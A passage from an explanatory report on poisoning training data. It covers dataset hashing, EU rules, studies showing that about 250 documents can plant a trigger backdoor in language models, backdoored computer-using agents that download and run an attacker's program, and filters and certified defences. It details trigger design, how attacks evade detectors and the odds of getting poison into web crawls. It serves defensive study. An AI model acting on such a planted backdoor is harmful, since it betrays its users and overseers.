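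The exact figures should be read with some caution. The 48 labels are only 0.5% of the dataset, but they are about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training. The highest setting in the experiment relabels 192 truck recordings, although the training set had only about 182. Accuracy also stayed unchanged, but if the untampered network recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered it by more than two points. These problems don't weaken the case for signing labels, because a signed root exposes any later change, whatever its effect on the network.

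### Data that were false before the first hash

The root of a Merkle tree, like any other hash, can't be used to detect labels that were already wrong when the owner signed it. Dahme counts a compromised labelling firm among the possible attackers, but if a dishonest labeller changes 48 labels before signing them, those labels will pass every check in the pipeline. The signature does identify who vouched for the labels, which helps once somebody has found the error.

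LAION-5B contained the links to suspected abuse images from the beginning, and no hash check would have removed them. LAION assembled its list from web data gathered up to September 2022 and computed its hashes the following March. If a maintainer hashes a fresh download months after the original one, any picture swapped in between will pass later hash checks. The safest time to compute the hash is when the maintainer first downloads and filters the picture.

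General web crawls have no trusted first version to hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and the NSA gives the same advice. This has the same weakness as the printing house's survey, which accepted whatever enough operators agreed on. The Pravda network consists of many websites, so counting sites would treat one publisher's claims as broad agreement. The developer would have to work out which sites are independent, which is much harder than counting them.

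### What officials ask for

The joint guidance of May 2025 adopts most of the study's proposals. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, co-wrote the guidance and announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The notice encourages defence contractors, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others to review the guidance, but does not require them to follow it.

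NSA and its co-authors divide the work between those who compile a dataset and those who use it:

- Compilers should hash all the raw data, download it again from time to time, and remove or review anything that has changed.
- Users should check the hashes when they download, and discard whatever fails.
- Users of encyclopedia snapshots should accept only those that a trusted party has verified.
- An organisation that can't afford to examine web-crawled data should not use it for now.

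The guidance also recommends that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of *known* compromised data. A supplier who has never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign one. The guidance partly makes up for this by asking suppliers to describe their filtering methods and give evidence that the methods work, but it concedes that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data.

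Its advice on telling an attack from the gradual ageing of a model could mislead. It suggests that slow changes in performance are probably natural and abrupt ones probably hostile. That may hold for crude attacks, but in Dahme's experiment an operator watching the overall accuracy would have seen no change, slow or abrupt.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which is law but does not apply yet, covers the data behind high-risk systems. It requires providers to have suitable practices for managing the data, including where it came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. The datasets must also be as free of errors as possible for their purpose. The article does not mention hashes or signatures, but a provider would find it hard to show where its data came from without some kind of provenance record.

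Article 15(5) requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" (as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin) to alter how a system performs. It lists data and model poisoning among the weaknesses that technical measures must address where appropriate. The measures must suit the risks and circumstances, so a provider has to judge whether it needs a signed Merkle tree or only a simple hash of the file.

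Both articles were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products, so a network that recommends drug doses as part of a medical device could fall under the later date. The printing house's network might not count as high-risk.

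These duties fall on the provider of the finished system. Publishing a list of web addresses does not by itself make an organisation the provider of a high-risk system, so the Act leaves the downstream developer to ask for hashes and check them.

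## The experiment in which 250 documents were enough

Text scraped from the open web has no trusted first version to hash, so a developer has to expect some poisoned documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The study was a joint project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than an outsider could plausibly plant.

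### Seventy-two models and a harmless backdoor

The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

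The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

They measured it with perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are improbable. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens, then:

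perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are far less probable, so gibberish has a perplexity in the hundreds. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

That threshold is a judgement about when the text is visibly degraded, but its exact value hardly affects the result, because with 250 documents the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. Anthropic's own account of the study shows about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 100 documents, the attack did not reliably work on any model.

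The researchers did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower than 250. Perplexity began to climb after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models, and after somewhere between 150 and 250 in the smallest.

### Why a percentage is the wrong measure

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the size of each dataset and shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of that dataset.

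| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The backdoor worked in both the smallest and the largest model, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest. Model size alone doesn't explain this, because the 600-million-weight model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents in the runs with half and double the data (6 billion and 24 billion tokens).

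The toy pump classifier behaves differently because every honest reading pulls the mean back. With a thousand honest "normal" readings instead of ten, the two false ones would have moved its boundary only to 2.01, not 2.67. A clean document, by contrast, doesn't contain the trigger, so it probably does little to correct what a language model has learned to do after the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out any dilution.

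A defence that assumes attackers must poison some minimum percentage of the data therefore fails, and it gets weaker as datasets grow. If a developer treats anything below 0.01% as harmless, the largest model in the study could be trained on up to 26 million poisoned tokens, or about 15,500 documents, which is 62 times as many as the attack needed.

Spot checks don't help much either. If the documents in that dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and a team that read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. Developers should judge a filter by how many poisoned documents it leaves. A filter that catches 90% would leave 25 out of 250, too few to matter in this experiment, but if an attacker planted 2,500, it would leave 250, which was enough.

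The poisoned share of the data still matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. For *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. The damage still shrinks as the poisoned share does, so adding clean data protects the model against this kind of attack.

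### Spacing, clean training and fine-tuning

To study poisoning in more detail, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from saved checkpoints. The backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. They varied how much of each poisoned batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

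The frequency of poisoned batches hardly mattered as long as the model trained on the same number of poisoned samples. Putting more poisoned samples in each batch made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and each batch is only one step regardless of how many poisoned samples it contains. This doesn't hinder an attacker on the open web, because their documents will usually end up in different batches.

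Earlier training on clean text gave no protection. Checkpoints taken a quarter of the way through the original run, halfway through and just before the end all learned the German backdoor after four fully poisoned batches. Each batch held 1,024 samples, which makes about 4,000 poisoned samples in total. The number an attacker needs may hardly depend on the size of the dataset, but it clearly depends on the behaviour and on how the poisoned samples are distributed across training.

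Training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor. In one run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. For example, if the first 100 steps lowered the rate by ten percentage points and the first 1,000 lowered it by twenty, it would take 10,000 to lower it by thirty. The speed also varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they drew no rule from this because they had only three mixtures to compare.

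Clean training can even make a backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped as clean training continued, so a tester is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many had to be poisoned. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor through OpenAI's public interface, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size.

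The step size had a larger influence. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned ones came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can weaken a backdoor in fine-tuning when the attacker has barely enough poisoned examples. The backdoor it tested makes a model answer one particular user in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened the effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples. A moderate amount of clean data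 could also strengthen the backdoor, so a developer can't rely on dilution as a defence.

### Harder behaviours and complete pipelines

None of the 72 models went through post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they say the result suggests that a few samples can poison models of any size.

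Souly and colleagues tried a small imitation of post-training by fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the unwanted behaviour was a switch to German, and a developer with an unknown backdoor wouldn't know what to train against.

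Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more demanding behaviour in a complete training pipeline. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned text, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. The finished models were agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made them issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

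With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero at all three sizes. With 2,500, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, that share rose to 92.7% for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another. The runs with fewer documents were not repeated, and their results were noisy. One with 50,000 documents scored 0.8%, less than the one with 2,500.

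The two document counts are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only about 200 tokens. Their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens of poison, an eighth of the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Their 2,500 documents contained slightly more than 420,000, but the attack still barely worked. Either the behaviour is harder to learn or post-training removes most of it, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. It shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor, but it doesn't contradict the gibberish result, which Hu and colleagues did not try to repeat.

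The attack again worked better on larger models. All three were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, but the more effective trigger's success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for poison without a trigger. Their poisoned documents praised one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Models with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect after this tuning, while the two largest models kept less than 15%.

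One likely reason for the disagreement is that post-training doesn't affect a backdoor if the trigger never appears during it, whereas a general preference can show in ordinary answers and fade as training changes them. An implanted fact is more like a general preference. It also competes with every document that states the truth, so 250 documents may be far too few to change a well-known fact but plenty to change an obscure one.

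An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. Anthropic argues that this was always the real limit, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted under other people's web pages:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments survived when software extracted the text.
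- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters of one open training dataset.

The product of these is about 0.13%, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million pages and think automated posting could reach that many. But they simulated the comments, and real sites may block bots. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training, which in their tests removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted claims.

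### Attempts outside the laboratory

The Pravda network can easily publish more than 250 pages, but it is harder to establish whether its propaganda has reached any model's weights or only turns up in live searches. An investigator could turn off search and ask the model again. If the false claim disappears, it came from the search; otherwise it is probably in the weights. The model may still have learned it from another source, and a comparison with a model trained before the network's pages appeared would help show whether it did.

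The network's edits to Wikipedia are more likely to reach a model's weights than its own sites are, since developers seek out Wikipedia for training. Even then, Graf and colleagues' results suggest that post-training would weaken a slant with no trigger. This is only weak reassurance, because their largest model was small by current standards.

DeepSeek R1's training was reportedly altered by poisoning, but Banerjee and Aarne cite only a write-up by the people who made the claim. A chatbot could also behave the same way if it found the planted text in a live search.

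The 250-document result is little help to the activists who hope to make chatbots useless, because general damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. In a dataset of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about six million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and all of them would have to pass the developer's filters. Nonsense that a chatbot picks up from the activists' pages in a live search is easier to deal with, since the operator can block the site.

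## Removing poisoned records before training

The best time to deal with poisoned records in a training set is before the training run. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several approximate unlearning methods, which avoid retraining the model, and found that these methods did not undo the poisoning.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cleans a set of images by comparing each one with about twenty images that someone has already checked. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, need no checked records. They rely on poisoned records producing unusual activations inside the network, and attackers have since found ways to avoid this.

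### Spectral signatures

Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers. The lists from the later layers are the network's features, and they reflect the patterns it has learned to detect. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". Only the mark identifies those planes as "bird", so training strengthens the network's response to it. This moves the marked planes' features away from those of the real birds in the same class.

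Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this drift to find the marked pictures:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take the features of every record in a class and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these centred features vary most.
4. Measure how far each record lies along that direction and square the result to get its score.
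5. Remove the records with the highest scores, then train a new network on the rest.

The defender has to guess the largest number of records an attacker could have added. The method removes one and a half times that number from each class.

In an example class of five records with two features each, records A to D are honest and E is poisoned. The class average is (3, 3).

| Record | Features | Centred features | Score |
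|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| C | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| D | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| E | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The centred features vary most along the diagonal, where both features rise together. A record's score is half the square of the sum of its two centred features. The five scores add up to 42, while the same calculation at right angles to the diagonal gives a total of 2. E's score is (4 + 4)² / 2 = 32, by far the highest, so the method removes E.

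Tran and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes of 5,000. They added 250 or 500 marked pictures to one class. With 500, the backdoor worked on about 90% or more of the marked test pictures, and in the main results the method left at most seven of the 500 in the data. In the worst case with 250, it missed 57, but retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74% to 2%. The method did not work when they ran it on the pixels instead of the features.

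They also proved a condition under which the method separates the two groups. If σ² is an upper limit on how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, it is enough that:

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The condition requires the averages to be 7.7σ apart when 10% of the records are poisoned, and about 1,550σ apart when 250 in 100 million are. The method can succeed without meeting the condition, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. Still, the formula shows why rare poison is hard to find this way. A handful of records hardly changes the direction in which a huge class varies most.

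The method also discards many good records. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes records from every class. With a guess of 250 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, it would remove 375 pictures from each class, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 would be clean.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) was published in the same month. Its method also trains a network on the untrusted data and examines the features one class at a time. It reduces each record's features to ten numbers, then splits the class into two groups using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around central values.

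K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** In their experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was usually 85 to 15.
- **Fit.** A standard measure called the silhouette score shows how well two groups describe the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the two ranges overlapped.
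- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect group and asks it to classify that group. Clean records mostly get their own label back, while marked stop signs labelled "speed limit" come back as stop signs.

Retraining worked best of the three methods but needs the most computation. A person can then inspect the suspect group. Averaging the images in one group from the "speed limit" class produced a recognisable stop sign with a note stuck to it.

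In its first tests, the method correctly classified 99.97% of handwritten digits as clean or poisoned, and made no errors on a set of traffic signs or a set of film reviews. Chen and colleagues wrote that they saw no obvious way to evade the defence, but called for more research on the question.

### When poisoned records look ordinary

Both methods rely on poisoned records differing measurably from clean ones. In the five-record example, suppose the attacker finds a poisoned record with features (2.5, 2.5) that still has the effect they want. The average moves to (2.1, 2.1), and the direction of greatest variation is still the diagonal. The poisoned record now scores 0.32, the same as A and C, while B and D score 0.72, so the method would remove clean records and keep the poisoned one.

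*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and even specified which class to search. The method flagged 135 images in each test. In most tests, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best one, they included about half of the poisoned images. The features of the poisoned and clean images barely differed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering also separates poisoned from clean images poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

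*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) presented attacks designed to suppress the difference between poisoned and clean records, which made several defences that rely on it ineffective. A small difference remained, but only an observer who already knew which records were poisoned could see it. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) uses a mathematical model of very wide networks to prove that poison closely resembling clean records can be effective yet undetectable by spectral methods. This result limits how much defenders can expect to gain from better measurements.

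Older methods such as spectral signatures still have uses. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models that process program code. Attacks on these models succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. Newer filters do better against the attacks their makers test. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned pictures, found at least 90% of the poisoned pairs in each of 19 datasets, while three rival filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%.

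Poisoned text is harder to filter, partly because a false statement can be well written. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran text from Poison Fountain, a source of material meant to poison models, through the quality classifier of a well-known open dataset. The classifier accepted 42.6% of it, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw web crawl. For three published attacks, filters kept the poisoned and clean versions at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. Anomaly detectors may not help either. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found no poisoned examples.

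Implanted false facts may be the hardest poisoned records to detect. A sentence that gives a drug's dose as 50 mg differs by one character from one that gives it as 5 mg, and the wording of neither shows which is true. To catch the false one, a filter needs outside knowledge of the right dose.

### How SAGE uses 22 checked images

Han and colleagues assume that an investigator has examined a few of the training images closely enough to know which are poisoned. For CIFAR-10, they use 22 such images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Because a classifier trained on so few images would memorise them, SAGE compares every other image with these 22 rather than fitting a model to them.

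To do this, it needs a network that gives similar images similar features. Han and colleagues train this feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes, as follows:

1. Draw 800 images, eight from each class, and divide them into four groups with two images per class in each.
2. Use one group as references, and predict the labels of the other 600 images only from their similarity to the references.
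3. Adjust the weights so that each image becomes more similar to references of its own class.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups as the references, then draw new images.

The extractor represents each image as a vector of 256 numbers. SAGE measures the cosine similarity of two of these vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Once the extractor is trained, its weights stay fixed. Each suspect image gets a score, which is an estimate of the probability that it is poisoned:

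score = (sum of e^(τ × similarity) over the poisoned examples) / (the same sum over all 22 examples)

The extractor also learns the number τ, which determines how much more the closest examples count than the rest. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples, 0.7 to the two clean examples of its own class and 0.1 to the other 18. The two poisoned examples contribute about 241,000, the two clean ones about 18,000 and the other 18 a total of 66. The score is 241,000 / 259,000 = 0.93, so SAGE removes the image. If the similarities were 0.7 to the poisoned examples and 0.8 to the clean ones of its class, the score would be 0.21 and SAGE would keep the image.

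The paper gives two values of τ, 13.0 and 3.5, for what seems to be the same setting. The choice matters because with 3.5, the first image would score 0.49 and stay in the data. Anyone using the method should first determine which value to use.

SAGE has a practical advantage over the two 2018 methods because it does not require training a network on the poisoned data first. Training the extractor took about half an hour on one graphics card, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

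### What SAGE removed

Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Three need no trigger and make the trained network misclassify one chosen image, which is the closest equivalent in image classification to an implanted fact. Each experiment on CIFAR-10 included 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the data. The ranges in the table cover three strengths of each attack.

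| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE | Poisoned images found | Clean images lost | Accuracy after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 0.6–1.0% | 92.6–94.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 0.7% | 93.7–94.3% |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 0.7–0.8% | 89.8–90.3% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% means one attack worked. Even if none worked, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

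Without a defence, accuracy was about 95% in every row. Removing so few images probably didn't cause the drop of about five points for gradient matching, because another defence in the comparison removed fewer than 250 images and also had an accuracy of about 90%. The networks trained after filtering may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way.

A defence can stop an attack by discarding much of the dataset, so it is important to count the images it removes. Against gradient matching at medium strength, SAGE and another method, EPIC, both held the attack's success rate to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 images, while EPIC removed about 20,000, or 40% of the dataset, including only about 60 of the 500 poisoned ones.

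SAGE was less thorough on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. It found 126 of the 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% (six of 20) to 10% (two of 20), though this sample is too small to tell us much about the size of the effect. Accuracy stayed at about 62%.

The other four attacks plant a backdoor. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with activation clustering and SPECTRE. Like the earlier spectral signatures method, SPECTRE scores records by how far their features deviate from the rest of the class. The table shows how often each backdoor worked.

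| Backdoor attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% |

Activation clustering beat SAGE on the first attack, though it lowered accuracy somewhat, and did almost nothing against the other three. SAGE helped against all four, but it left a backdoor that still works 46% of the time, which is a serious problem. FLARE was the only defence that did better than SAGE on the last three attacks, but it reduced accuracy to between 46% and 55%.

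### The price of a verified set

Other defences need a verified clean set, meaning records that someone has checked and found free of poison. Han and colleagues list methods that need 100 clean images, others that need 1,000 and one that by default needs 10,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. A large set is expensive to check and likely to contain mistakes. In an earlier study they cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same study found that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector worse than guessing.

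SAGE needs far fewer checked images, but they must include two poisoned ones, which someone has to find. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who recognises every poisoned image would have to check about 200 images on average to find two. An inspector who misses 86% of the poisoned images would have to check about 1,400. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, even a perfect inspector would have to read about 800,000 to find two. SAGE therefore seems better suited to cleaning up after someone has discovered an attack than to discovering one.

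Some of the examples chosen as clean may also be poisoned. All 500 poisoned images in these experiments belong to one class, where they make up a tenth of the pictures. If inspectors missed 86% of them, there would be about a one in six chance that at least one of the two "clean" examples from that class was poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test how much damage this would do.

Checking examples from every class matters more than checking many of them. When Han and colleagues drew the clean examples at random, SAGE discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when every class was represented. A class with no clean example has nothing of its own kind to match, so its images can end up closest to a poisoned one. (The figure of 200 doesn't agree with the main results, where SAGE lost between about 270 and 510 clean images, but the gap between the two ways of sampling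 is much larger than this discrepancy.)

SAGE still depends on resemblance, in this case among the poisoned records. A tight cluster of false records gets past the printing house's density filter, but SAGE can find the whole cluster once an investigator has confirmed two of its members. An attacker could respond by making the poisoned records more varied. Han and colleagues expect this would weaken each record's effect, but they leave testing it to future work. They also warn that the extractor, which was trained on everyday photographs, may do worse on medical images, and that other kinds of data would need separate tests.

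### A million false alarms

A filter's false-alarm rate is the share of good records that it wrongly discards. Suppose 250 of a developer's 100 million documents are poisoned. A filter that catches all 250 but has a false-alarm rate of 1% will also discard about a million good documents. SAGE had the same false-alarm rate in its worst result on CIFAR-10, but poisoned images were 4,000 times as common in that test.

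| Filter | Poisoned records caught | Good records discarded | Poisoned share of the discarded records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE on 50,000 images, 1% false alarms | 490 of 500 | 506 | 49% |
| Text filter on 100 million documents, 1% false alarms | 250 of 250 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| Text filter on 100 million documents, 0.01% false alarms | 250 of 250 | 10,000 | 2.4% |

One in 4,000 of the documents that the second filter discarded is poisoned. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person more than eight years of full-time work.

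If nobody needs to read the flagged documents, losing a million of them may not matter. The quality classifier that rated Poison Fountain so highly already rejects almost nine in ten English web pages, so developers are used to discarding far more than 1%. But a filter that looks for unusual records will discard unusual good records more often than ordinary ones. If only 2,000 documents in the dataset discuss a rare disease, the filter could remove half of them and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. The model would then learn less about the disease, and the few poisoned documents that got through would make up a larger share of its training data on the subject.

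Running a second filter on the discarded documents helps recover good ones if its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 10,000 good documents would fail both. In practice, two filters that look for unusual features tend to make the same mistakes. Any poisoned document that either filter misses will also stay in the data.

Published results often omit the false-alarm rate needed for this calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters for retrieval systems, and 12 did not report the rate at the threshold in use. Some evaluations report only how well a filter ranks poisoned documents above clean ones, which can hide failures at the threshold. After the attack changed, one filter in the study still ranked documents well but missed 98.6% of the poisoned ones at its fixed threshold. Han and colleagues report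 what SAGE removed, but their "false positives" of 35% to 51% are the share of removed images that were clean. The false-alarm rate, as defined here, was about 1% or less.

### Why later checks are still needed

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a poisoning effect in language models that persisted despite every data filter they tried and despite having another model paraphrase the training examples. They recommend also inspecting the model's internals and auditing the finished model. Filtering is still worthwhile, since some of the same filters caught every poisoned example from a more ordinary backdoor attack.

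*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences against poisoning by when they act. Some clean the data before training, some reduce the influence of bad records during training, and some test the finished model or its inputs. A developer who uses all three doesn't need the data filter to be perfect. How strict the filter should be depends on what the later checks can catch and how much data there is.

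A strict filter makes sense for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, because people can read everything it flags, but on a web crawl it would flag more records than people could read.

If a later audit uncovers a backdoor and investigators trace it to even two of the records that caused it, those records give SAGE the poisoned examples it needs to search the rest of the data. The developer would still have to retrain the model on the remaining data.

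## Training so that a few bad records cannot change an answer

Even a good filter leaves some poisoned records in the data. A developer can still limit the harm by training so that a few records, whatever they contain, cannot change a given answer. The guarantee for each answer is a proven number called the certified bound. If the bound is 11, an attacker cannot change the answer by adding or removing any 11 records.

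### Fifty models and one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method on which much of the later work builds:

1. A hash function assigns each training record to one of k groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. When a question comes in, all k models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

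This hash doesn't have to be cryptographic, but it must depend on the record alone. If the developer assigned records to groups in turn, one extra record at the start of the list would push every later record into the next group and could change all the models. With the hash, the extra record changes only one group. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each group and fix the random seed.

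An inserted or deleted record can therefore change at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst about that vote, namely that a single record can turn the model to any answer the attacker likes. The most damaging switch takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Rounding down gives:

certified bound = floor((votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2)

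Suppose 50 models diagnose a pump. The bearing gets 35 votes, the seal gets 12 and other parts get three. The lead is 23, so the bound is floor(23/2) = 11. If 11 votes switch from the bearing to the seal, the bearing still wins 24 to 23, but with a twelfth switch the seal wins 24 to 23. An even lead allows a tie, which Levine and Feizi break in favour of the answer that comes first in a fixed list. With 35 votes to 13, the bound is 11 if the bearing comes first and 10 if the seal does.

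Altering a record can affect two models' votes, so a bound of 11 covers 11 planted records but only five altered ones. Suppose the hash is the remainder when the pump reading, in tenths, is divided by 50. A reading of 1.2 goes to group 12, and an attacker who changes it to 3.0 moves it to group 30. Group 12 loses a record and group 30 gains one, so both groups' models may change their votes. If the attacker changes only the label and the hash ignores labels, the record stays in its group and only one vote is at risk.

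The developer can use the bound without a clean copy of the data. If the file already contains up to 11 planted records, training without them would have given the same answer. But the developer can't tell whether the file contains 11 planted records or 12. The bound also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the honest records share a mistake, the models will give the same wrong answer, and that answer will get a high bound.

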